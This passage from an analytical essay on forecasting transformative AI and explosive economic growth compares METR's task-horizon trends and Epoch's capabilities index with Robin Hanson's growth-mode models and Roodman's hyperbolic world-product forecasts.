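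The trend has already had one small test. In mid-January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. Extrapolating the long-run trend alone gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, was more cautious, because the interval was too wide to tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

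By November, Benjamin Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours estimated that the most powerful available models had a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours, as Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That is above Cotra's central guess but inside her original range. Starting from 12 hours in February, the 89-day trend would have reached about 110 hours by mid-November, and the 196-day trend about 33. If Todd's figure refers to 50% success, as METR's headline numbers do, it favours the 196-day trend, the slowest of the three. But he inferred the figure from a different measure of capability and didn't time anyone on tasks of that length.

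### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines AI models' scores on many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because no single test has to cover the whole range, researchers can keep using the index after models have mastered some of the tests. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

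Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Fourteen points a year is then 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, almost the same as METR's figure for models since 2023. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year would be a doubling every 111 days. This is only partly an independent check of METR's figure, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had measured.

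Steady growth on the index does not support the idea that progress keeps speeding up, at least among released models, but unreleased models complicate this. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and found that, on the company's own index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR thinks AI help with the research caused most of the increase. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could suggest one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, but thinks the internal models rule that out.

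METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier for a while, even if the frontier isn't speeding up. Epoch's index is therefore the better guide for forecasting the field, and Anthropic's is an early sign that the rate may change.

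### Long tasks and reliable success

METR's January tasks included only 31 that take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which left few failures to show where its ability ended. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 167-hour horizon in the example is about ten times that length, so those tasks could not confirm the forecast even if it came true.

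METR has since extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that the new set has much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The longer tasks let the tests measure more capable models, but cost still limits how long the tasks can be. Timing one professional on a month-long task costs a month's pay, and METR needs many such tasks, with several people attempting each.

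A 50% success rate is also a low standard for many uses. It can be very valuable when a person checks the output and discards the failures. Software that works unattended for customers needs to succeed 95% to 99.9% of the time, according to a passage on the newsletter page *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. On the curve above with b = 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has a 95% chance of success only on tasks of up to 38 minutes, and 99.9% only on tasks of up to 43 seconds.

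METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% one, so a stricter standard delays the date without changing the slope. Naam gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, which is 5.4 doublings short of a working month. Counting from May 2026, when METR published its measurement, the 80% horizon would reach a working month in August 2027 at the fastest rate and in March 2029 at the slowest. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

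### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can score the results. Office work often depends on other people, unstated knowledge and goals that change. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that none of the models in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR has also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

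Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate that OpenAI's models do real work with 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Forecasters infer lengths 33 and 41 times longer from benchmarks. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would delay a forecast by about 15 months on the 89-day trend and by 2.7 years on the 196-day one. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case no fixed delay would be enough.

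OpenAI's published figures partly support him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, while the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. METR's formula, fitted to the midpoints of those two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's trend since 2023. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the agents improved most on the longer tasks, which lowered b from 1.0 to 0.66.

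So performance on real work may be following the benchmark trend fairly closely at one standard of reliability while hardly improving at a higher one. The calculation is rough because it rests on two ranges of task length and the 80% figures lie far below both. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

Judgement is harder still to measure. In METR's November tests, models had to design new ways of testing AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), an earlier METR study, reports similar exponential growth in fields such as self-driving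 and computer use, from very different starting levels. But those fields also had scores to extrapolate, which researchers don't yet have for much of the judgement that goes into research.

### Spending

The trend also depends on investment. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, partly in the hope of keeping METR's curve rising, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Investment can't grow much faster than the economy forever, and if it slowed, a trend measured during the boom might slow too. The Lucas critique applies here as well, except that the trend would slow down instead of speeding up.

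Moore's Law held through decades of rising costs, so a trend's dependence on spending isn't enough alone to predict when it will end. The evidence on how much of the recent growth comes from spending is mixed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR, which saw the company's internal data, is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR also saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

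Using the models is also getting more expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. Time horizons don't include this cost, and a model that can do a month's work may still be too expensive for most people who want to use it.

### From a capability date to an economic break

Forecasters can use a capability trend to estimate when a model will pass a particular test at a particular success rate, but not to decide which test matters. Nobody has established that machines can replace AI researchers or office workers once they reach a horizon of 167 hours, or of any other length. METR says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. METR's task times are closer to how long a new employee would take than to how long someone who knows the project would take, and most jobs include a good deal of work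 that isn't programming.

A Singularity in Hanson's economic sense requires world output to start doubling much faster, but neither METR's chart nor Epoch's index measures output. To forecast output from these trends, a forecaster has to add assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt the models, what the models will cost to run, and how much production will still be limited by people, factories and experiments. Someone could accept that the time horizon will reach a working month in January 2027 and still expect the world economy to keep doubling about every fifteen years.

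## The transitions to farming and industry as the reference class

Hanson forecasts output directly, from the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. World output took about 900 years to double in the farming era and now takes 15 to 25 years. If the next jump is as large as those two, the economy will double every few weeks.

### Two million years of world product

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product from 2 million BC to the end of the twentieth century. He measures world product by the number of people it could support at subsistence level. The figures below come from the May 2000 revision of the paper, which he last revised in December 2000.

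Nobody recorded output in prehistory, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population. Where most people live close to subsistence, population grows faster when each person produces more, and De Long assumed the relation was linear. For the years before 10,000 BC, Hanson used newer population estimates, which start at about 10,000 people two million years ago and reach half a million by 750,000 BC. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to analyse economic output, rather than population, over such a long period. The ancient figures are rough guesses, which is a weakness of every model of long-run growth.

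Hanson's central idea is that hardly any invention changes the growth rate of the whole economy. Writing, the printing press and electricity all contributed to growth, but each belongs to an era in which the economy's doubling time was roughly constant. He calls such an era a growth mode. A faster mode begins in a small part of the economy, such as a few farming villages in a world of hunters. That part keeps growing at its own rate until it makes up most of the economy, and the whole economy then grows at that rate.

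### Two models of the same history

The simpler of his two models adds up several quantities that each grow at a constant rate. The fast-growing quantities start tiny but eventually overtake the slow-growing ones. A sum of four such quantities fits the data with an average error of 1.8%.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Halvings of the doubling time | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
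| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | over 6.3 |

The fourth column gives the size of each jump. Farming's 8.1 halvings of the doubling time mean output began to double about 270 times as fast (2 to the power 8.1). Alongside the four terms, Hanson includes animal brains for comparison, because he thinks an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a large enough brain. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume relative to body size every 50 million, which together imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years.

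The 58-year mode doesn't correspond to anything obvious in history. Hanson thinks the model needs it only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from one growth rate to the next, whereas growth sped up gradually over the last three centuries. His second model therefore has a setting for abruptness. It combines an old mode x with a new mode y in what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

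C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

The growth rate of C is an average of the growth rates of x and y, weighted by x^a and y^a. Suppose the new mode is twice as large as the old one. If the power a is 1, the function is a plain sum and the new mode has two-thirds of the weight. The new mode has 84% of the weight if a is 2.4, but only 52% if a is 0.094. So the higher the power, the faster the economy switches to the new growth rate.

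| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Halvings of the doubling time | Doublings of world product | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson interprets the powers in economic terms. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so the change from hunting to farming was abrupt. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better tools, so those two modes grew together and the change was gradual. In the fitted model, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way between the hunting and farming rates. The equivalent period for the change from farming to industry runs from about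 1806 to 2234.

The doubling time of 6.3 years in the industrial row means growth of 11.6% a year, and the world economy has never sustained anything close to that. When Hanson circulated a draft in March 2000 that put the date at 2019, the programmer Hal Finney at first thought the date was a typo, as he wrote in the mailing-list thread *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*. Hanson concedes that the label "industry" is hard to take literally if the old mode still made up most of the economy in 2000. He suggests that the new mode might instead be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. His evidence is that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, but he calls this evidence weak.

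Both models have eight adjustable parameters, but the CES model, which Hanson prefers, fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%. The choice of model greatly affects the forecast, though it makes little difference when describing the past.

### Extrapolating the next jump

Hanson assumes that the next jump will shorten the doubling time by about as much as an earlier one did. In the CES model, the doubling time starts at 6.3 years, or 329 weeks.

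| Jump used as a guide | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 34 million ÷ 224,000 = 152 | 2.2 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 224,000 ÷ 909 = 246 | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 ÷ 6.3 = 144 | 2.3 weeks |

These figures match Hanson's apart from rounding. He calls the result a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 70-million-fold in a year.

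The sum model gives no such precise forecast. Across its four jumps, the doubling time halved between 1.9 and 8.1 times. Its current doubling time is 15 years, so the next could be 4 years, 1 year, about 5 weeks or just under 3 weeks. The two models fit the past almost equally well, but their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 100.

To estimate the date of the jump, Hanson assumes that the industrial era will last about as many doublings as an earlier era. In the CES model, industry passed farming's number of doublings in 1976 and hunting's in 1996. If the industrial era lasts 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the jump comes in 2072. The sum model gives 1963, 2032 and 2066 using the three previous modes, and 2162 using brain growth.

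He also tries counting doublings only from the date when a mode becomes the largest. Industry becomes the largest in 2020, and farming lasted about 7.5 doublings by this count. If industry lasts as many doublings, at 6.3 years each, the next jump comes 47 years later, in 2067. The same method gives 2075 using hunting and 2120 using brain growth. The paper's estimates therefore range from 1963 to 2162.

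Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, describes what a jump would look like if it were as gradual as the change to industry:

| Year | World growth |
|---|---|
| 2040 | 6% |
| 2042 | 8% |
| 2043 | 14% |
| 2044 | 50% |
| 2045 | 150% |
| 2046 | 500% |

In 2041 the rise would be no bigger than an ordinary yearly fluctuation. If this is right, steady growth today is hardly any evidence against a jump ten years from now.

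### How the forecast changed

Hanson's forecast became faster and then more tentative as he revised it.

| Version | New doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| March 2000 | Weeks | Within a century |
| May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Within a century |
| December 2000 | Days | Within a century |
| 2004 | 7 to 16 days | Within about 70 years |
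| 2008 | A week to a month | "Overdue", or about 2075 |

The first entry comes from *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list announcement by Hanson (1998), and its range is wide, like the sum model's. By March 2000, Hanson had written in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000) that "we should expect" a dramatic transition. In April, he posted an abstract to the same thread that called this "a fantastic and radical prediction". In December, he wrote in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear. By then he was forecasting a shorter doubling time than in any earlier version, but he stated the forecast less confidently.

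The 2008 version, *Economics Of The Singularity*, appeared in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In it, Hanson writes that the economy now doubles in about 15 years, that earlier jumps sped growth up by a factor of 60 to 250, and that another would bring the doubling time down to "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The published range fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years, which gives 9 to 38 days.

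Even then, the factor of 60 is inconsistent with the 6.3 years, because it comes from dividing farming's 900 years by the observed 15. Dividing by 6.3 gives 144. A consistent forecast is either three weeks to three months, from observed growth, or 9 to 16 days, from the CES model. Both forecasts are extraordinary, but the slower one doesn't require growth to have already been heading for 11.6% a year.

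The date of 2075 depends on the same unstated assumption, that growth will keep accelerating as the CES model predicts. The essay counts ten industrial doublings so far, against nine for hunting and seven for farming, and concludes that a jump already seems overdue. Six more doublings would match the 16 of brain growth. At 15 years each, those six would last until about 2098. They would end around 2075 only if growth accelerated as the model predicts.

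### Why Hanson expects machine labour to cause it

We can't tell from the growth data what will cause the next jump, so Hanson looks for an input important enough to produce one. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, transport, communications and construction each make up a small part of the economy, so making one of them almost free would raise total output only a little. Even advanced nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which he puts at under 10% of American output. Labour is a much larger input, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

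Machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing a jump. IEEE Spectrum's essay compares work to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. When machines took over the assembly of cars, designing cars became more valuable because people still had to do it. The remaining human work keeps gaining value in this way as long as there is plenty of high ground, meaning tasks that machines can't yet do. But if a large share of human tasks lies on a wide plateau, a small further improvement in machines could let them take over nearly all of those tasks.

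Hanson gives three reasons why growth would then speed up. Firms could build workers far faster than parents can raise and educate them. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. And a faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on improving them.

He thought the most likely route was whole brain emulation, copying a particular person's brain into a computer. Like Kurzweil's plan, it starts with brain scans, but researchers would only have to model how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, not understand how thinking works. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy perhaps only thousands.

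In 2004 he guessed that software able to do nearly all human tasks could be centuries away at the rate of progress then, while brain emulation would probably succeed within about fifty years. So far, software has advanced much faster than emulation. The 2008 essay reported a model of 10,000 neurons from a rat's brain. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring map is also not a working emulation. Meanwhile, language models have begun to do some of their developers' research. This doesn't weaken the growth forecast, which requires cheap machine workers but doesn't require them to be emulations.

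Hanson himself raised a more serious objection in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), arguing that a single new technology was unlikely to push the economy into very fast growth. Production needs many inputs, including land, energy, trained people, distribution and legal approval. If one becomes cheap, the others still limit output. To speed up growth, a technology would have to raise the return on the worst investment that anyone still makes, which means improving almost every kind of capital. He expected new technologies to accumulate and bring fast growth, but only after about a century and a half.

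When Finney forwarded the 2004 essay to a mailing list, he asked how Hanson would reconcile the two. The 2008 essay offers a possible answer. Labour goes into almost everything, so cheap machine labour might meet the 1998 condition. The disagreement is then about how much work machines would not do.

Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Even if machines take over most tasks, the slow tasks left to people limit total output. Jones expects these weak links to delay AI's effect by decades but not prevent it. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and he thinks the rate could exceed 5% once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links. At 5%, income doubles every 14 years.

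Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in AI capabilities but think growth above 10% in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a baseline. Their forecast doesn't extend to 2080 or 2100, so Hanson's could still be right. The economist Anton Korinek thinks fully automating AI research could cause a growth explosion within three years (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). Korinek and Jones both now work for Anthropic, though Jones finished his paper before the company approached him.

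Even the fastest growth scenarios in this debate are usually much slower than Hanson's. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. It advises against high confidence in even that rate, because the supporting models have only worked under conditions unlike those they are now used to predict.

### Hanson's later views

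Hanson forecasts a sudden jump in the economy, but he argues against the idea that one AI system could improve itself rapidly and overtake everyone else. One reason he gives, in a passage from his book *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces, is that in 60 years of AI research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to its performance. He thinks capability comes from a great mass of useful detail, which takes an entire economy to build up.

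In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson asked people worried about AI for an outside-view model of why it might come soon. He also suggested tracking how much work in the US has been automated, a different reference class from the growth modes that leads to a different forecast. A guest on the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* said that Hanson likes to extend the trend in automation, and that doing so suggests full automation will take centuries. The guest rejects that conclusion.

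The two forecasts could be compatible if something other than automation causes the next jump. But Hanson argued that only cheap machine labour seems important enough to cause it. Someone who accepts that argument has to explain why the slow automation trend would break within the century, and the growth data don't show why. The plateau might explain it, since the measured share of automated work would then stay low until shortly before it rose steeply.

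### Two transitions

Two past jumps allow only an imprecise forecast of the next one. In the CES model, farming sped growth up by a factor of 246 and industry by 144. If the logarithms of such factors are normally distributed, a standard prediction interval gives a 50% chance that the next doubling time is between 8 and 19 days, but the 95% interval runs from less than an hour to 12 years. A doubling time of 12 years would be a slowdown from the model's current 6.3 years.

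Adding brain growth as a third case narrows the 95% interval to between three days and eight weeks. Most of the forecast's precision therefore depends on whether growth in the largest animal brain is the same kind of event as growth in an economy. Hanson says that brain size doesn't translate directly into world product.

He also chose the eras after seeing the data, so the real uncertainty is larger than either interval suggests. He counts "perhaps four" such events in a June 2008 blog post quoted in the forum post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The IEEE Spectrum essay suggests that the growth of the universe might be an even earlier era. The 2004 essay finds that each mode grew 150 to 300 times as fast as the one before, while the 2008 essay gives a range of 60 to 250. The range changed because he used a different figure for industry.

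The December 2000 version argues that if the next jump is like the earlier ones, a dramatic change this century is hard to avoid. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes this and replies that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed. It still accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess.

The class can also be tested on its own past. The table below shows what each jump in the CES model would have forecast for the next, assuming the earlier figures were known exactly.

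| Jump forecast | Doubling time forecast | CES model's estimate | Date forecast | CES model's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1,480 years | 909 years | about AD 1.6 million | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 3.7 years | 6.3 years | about AD 3230 | 2020 |

The forecasts of speed are within a factor of two, though the industrial one is four times too fast if the right comparison is the observed 15 years. Both forecast dates are much too late. Hanson also concluded that the timing is less reliable than the growth rate. When he refitted the CES model using only data up to 1900, he got almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but a transition date of 2060 instead of 2020.

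That test also favours the sum model, which he likes less. Using data up to 1900, the sum model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the CES model predicted 22-fold. World product grew 37-fold. This is a good reason to take the sum model's range of three weeks to four years more seriously than the CES model's 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, though one successful century doesn't prove the sum model right.

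The pattern also has to break fairly soon after the next jump. If the next era lasts for 7.6 to 16 doublings of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks each, it will end after 10 to 37 weeks, and the following era will start with a doubling time of about an hour. Hanson accepts that growth would hit fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. The past data can't rule out that the pattern will break even before the next jump. Hanson replies to the charge of absurdity that similar forecasts would have seemed just as absurd to hunters and farmers. That is a fair answer to someone who rejects the forecast only because it is strange, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely.

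### How farming spread

Farming spread slowly by the standards of a human life. Dates from early farming sites in Europe show that it moved north-west from Greece at around one kilometre a year and reached Britain about 4000 BC, some three thousand years after it first entered the continent. Ancient DNA shows that much of this spread was migration, as descendants of Anatolian farmers settled land where hunters had lived. Three thousand years is still little more than 1% of one doubling time in the hunting era, so Hanson is right to describe the change as sudden on his timescale.

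The world figures for growth afterward are also similarly slow. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* quotes The Economist's estimate of 0.1% a year for the 17 centuries before 1700. A doubling time of 909 years works out to 0.08% a year.

It is less certain that farming caused the speed-up. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, Population Growth, and Statistical Analysis of the Radiocarbon Record*, used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough measure of population. They found that population grew about 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. Societies taking up farming grew no faster than contemporary hunter-gatherers.

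If counts of radiocarbon dates are a reliable measure of population, hunter populations after the last Ice Age were already growing about 130 times as fast as the hunting mode in Hanson's table. His doubling time of 224,000 years would then be an average over many booms and collapses, and the jump in growth might have come from a warmer and steadier climate as much as from a new way of producing food. This would weaken the analogy with AI, because a change of climate is not a more productive sector taking over the economy. However, the counts are an indirect measure and depend on what has survived and where archaeologists have dug.

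People also invented farming more than once. It seems to have begun independently in several places, including South-west Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. These cases are useful separate evidence on whether hunter-gatherers tend to develop farming when conditions allow it, especially since the peoples of the Americas had no contact with farmers elsewhere.

The separate origins of farming are less useful for Hanson's forecast. They all fall within the last 12,000 years or so, although modern humans are around 300,000 years old. This suggests that they shared a cause, such as a change in climate, so they are not independent evidence about timing. They also don't give separate figures for the speed-up, because Hanson's data cover only the world as a whole, though a researcher could estimate such figures from population growth before and after farming in each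 region. Industry offers even less evidence, since it began in Britain and other countries largely copied it. The class therefore still contains two jumps in the economy, although one of them began in several places.

### Growth since 2000

Hanson's models also imply forecasts for the years since he published them. The sum model predicts that world output would multiply by about 3.1 between 2000 and 2025. The CES model predicts about 3.8, because growth in that model rises from about 5% a year to almost 6%. Actual growth was around 3% a year at market exchange rates, or 3.5% after adjusting for price differences between countries, so output multiplied by roughly 2.1 to 2.4.

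Both models' forecasts were too high, and the CES model missed by more. It put the halfway point of the transition to industry in 2020, with growth still speeding up, but the slowdown started well before 2000. A commenter on the web page *Hyperbolic growth* points out that world growth was a little under 6% in 1955, and that output then doubled about four times while the growth rate fell by almost half. Earlier in history, the commenter says, four doublings had always brought a clear rise in the rate. A later jump could still happen, but the forecasts of a doubling time of one to two weeks depend on the 6.3-year doubling time, which now looks doubtful.

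The "overdue" claim also needs adjusting. Industry has now completed about 11 doublings, more than farming or hunting did. If it lasts as many doublings as brain growth did, it has five left. At 20 to 23 years each, those would end between about 2125 and 2140 instead of in 2075.

Industry has already multiplied world product by more than a thousand, compared with about 480 for the hunting era and 190 for the farming era. Passing those totals makes a jump to a new mode more likely only if something builds up during an era. Hanson suggests that each new mode needs a minimum scale, so that industry, for example, was impossible until there were enough farmers. If the next mode has such a threshold, it is higher than we would expect from the two earlier eras, by an unknown amount.

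A forecaster without a theory of thresholds could assume that the chance of a jump is the same in every doubling. World product has doubled about 27 times (8.9 for hunting, 7.6 for farming and 10 to 11 for industry) with two jumps, which suggests a rate of about 7% per doubling. At recent growth rates, world product would double three to four more times before 2100, so the chance of a jump by then would be between 20% and 25%.

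## Accelerating world growth as the reference class

Hanson divides economic history into a few eras of constant growth, with jumps between them. Other economists read the same figures as one long acceleration, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. A forecaster who agrees with them extends the curve instead of guessing the size of the next jump. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) fits such a curve to 12,000 years of world product. The median date at which the curve reaches infinity is 2047.

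### The equation

Suppose that the growth rate of world product, Y, is proportional to Y raised to some power B. Then

dY/dt = aY^(1+B),

where a is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, dividing both sides by Y^(1+B) and integrating gives

Y = [aB(T − t)]^(−1/B),

which is infinite at date T. The time left, T − t, is proportional to Y^(−B), so every doubling of output shrinks it by the factor 2^(−B), and each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. When B is 1, each takes half as long, as in Yudkowsky's example of programs that design their own computers. When B is 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for world product, each takes 68% as long.

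The time left also equals 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. With B at 0.55, an economy growing by 3% a year is about 61 years from infinity, so growth can look ordinary less than a lifetime before the date.

### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained why growth might follow this equation. In his model, output on a fixed amount of land is A·P^α, where A is the level of technology, P is population, and α is less than 1 because each extra worker adds less than the one before. If population always grows until income per person falls back to a subsistence level m, then A·P^α = mP, or P^(1−α) = A/m. Better technology then raises population but not long-run income per person, and population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.

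Now suppose that everyone has the same chance of coming up with a useful idea, and that ideas spread to everyone. Technology then grows at a rate cP, where c is a constant, and

(1/P)·dP/dt = [c/(1 − α)]·P.

This is the accelerating equation with B = 1. Kremer tested it on population estimates from a million years ago to 1960 and found a B of 1.22, as Roodman reports.

Output can accelerate in a similar way. Roodman's essay for Coefficient Giving imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. This triples each input, from 2 to 6, and raises output ninefold, to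 36. Ideas cause the acceleration because everyone can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a physical tool like a plough.

### The doomsday forecast of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had found the pattern decades before Kremer explained it. In 1960 they published a paper in Science called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, in which they fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives their formula as

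N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

which corresponds to a B of 1.01. The decimal 0.87 puts the infinity in mid-November. The exact day was a joke, since the 13th was von Foerster's birthday, according to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

The table below compares the formula with the population figures that Roodman uses.

| Year | Formula (millions) | Estimated population (millions) |
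|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 168 |
| 1000 | 187 | 265 |
| 1700 | 580 | 603 |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,563 |
| 1960 | 2,792 | 3,042 |
| 1990 | 5,034 | 5,269 |
| 2000 | 6,885 | 6,077 |
| 2019 | 23,219 | 7,620 |

Thirty years after publication, the formula was still within 5% of the true population. By 2019 it gave three times the true population. For the start of 2026 it gives 205 billion people, but the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

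The acceleration had stopped long before the formula visibly failed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half, as the average number of children per woman dropped from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. But the formula predicted growth of only 1.7% in 1968, so the population was already above the predicted total and stayed above it until about 1994. Anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the slowdown a quarter of a century late.

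Von Foerster and his colleagues never expected an infinite population, as *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out. Population could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without a radical change in fertility, as AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes, so the curve had to fail. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth* confirms that population growth was hyperbolic in the past but finds that it no longer is, and predicts that population will peak and then decline.

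World product doesn't have the same biological limit, because income per person can rise. *A Compact Mathematical Model* finds that output from AD 1 to 1973 followed a hyperbola with a squared denominator, which means a B of 0.5. AI Impacts gets 0.5 to 0.75 from De Long's figures. These values are lower than Kremer's, but any B above zero still implies that output reaches infinity in finite time.

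### Roodman's forecast

Earlier researchers mostly drew a smooth curve through the data and treated the distance between the curve and the data as error. Roodman adds a random shock to growth at every moment, and each shock affects everything that follows. A plague might delay an invention by centuries, along with all the growth it would have brought.

He then simulates thousands of alternative histories starting in 10,000 BC. Half of them reach infinity by 1527. In a sample of twenty, one reaches it before 3000 BC, while others still haven't by AD 5000. Simulations that start in 2019 vary much less, with a median of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years on either side.

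The choice of data makes a large difference.

| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World product since 1 million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| The same, one year per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World product since 10,000 BC, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| The same, one year per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Population since 10,000 BC, one year per decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 |
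| De Long's world product, 10,000 BC to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Roodman mildly prefers the fourth row because he thinks history before language may have followed different rules and short-term fluctuations in the yearly figures bias B downward. The first four rows use the same series for world product, but their dates span 32 years. The last row's date has already passed.

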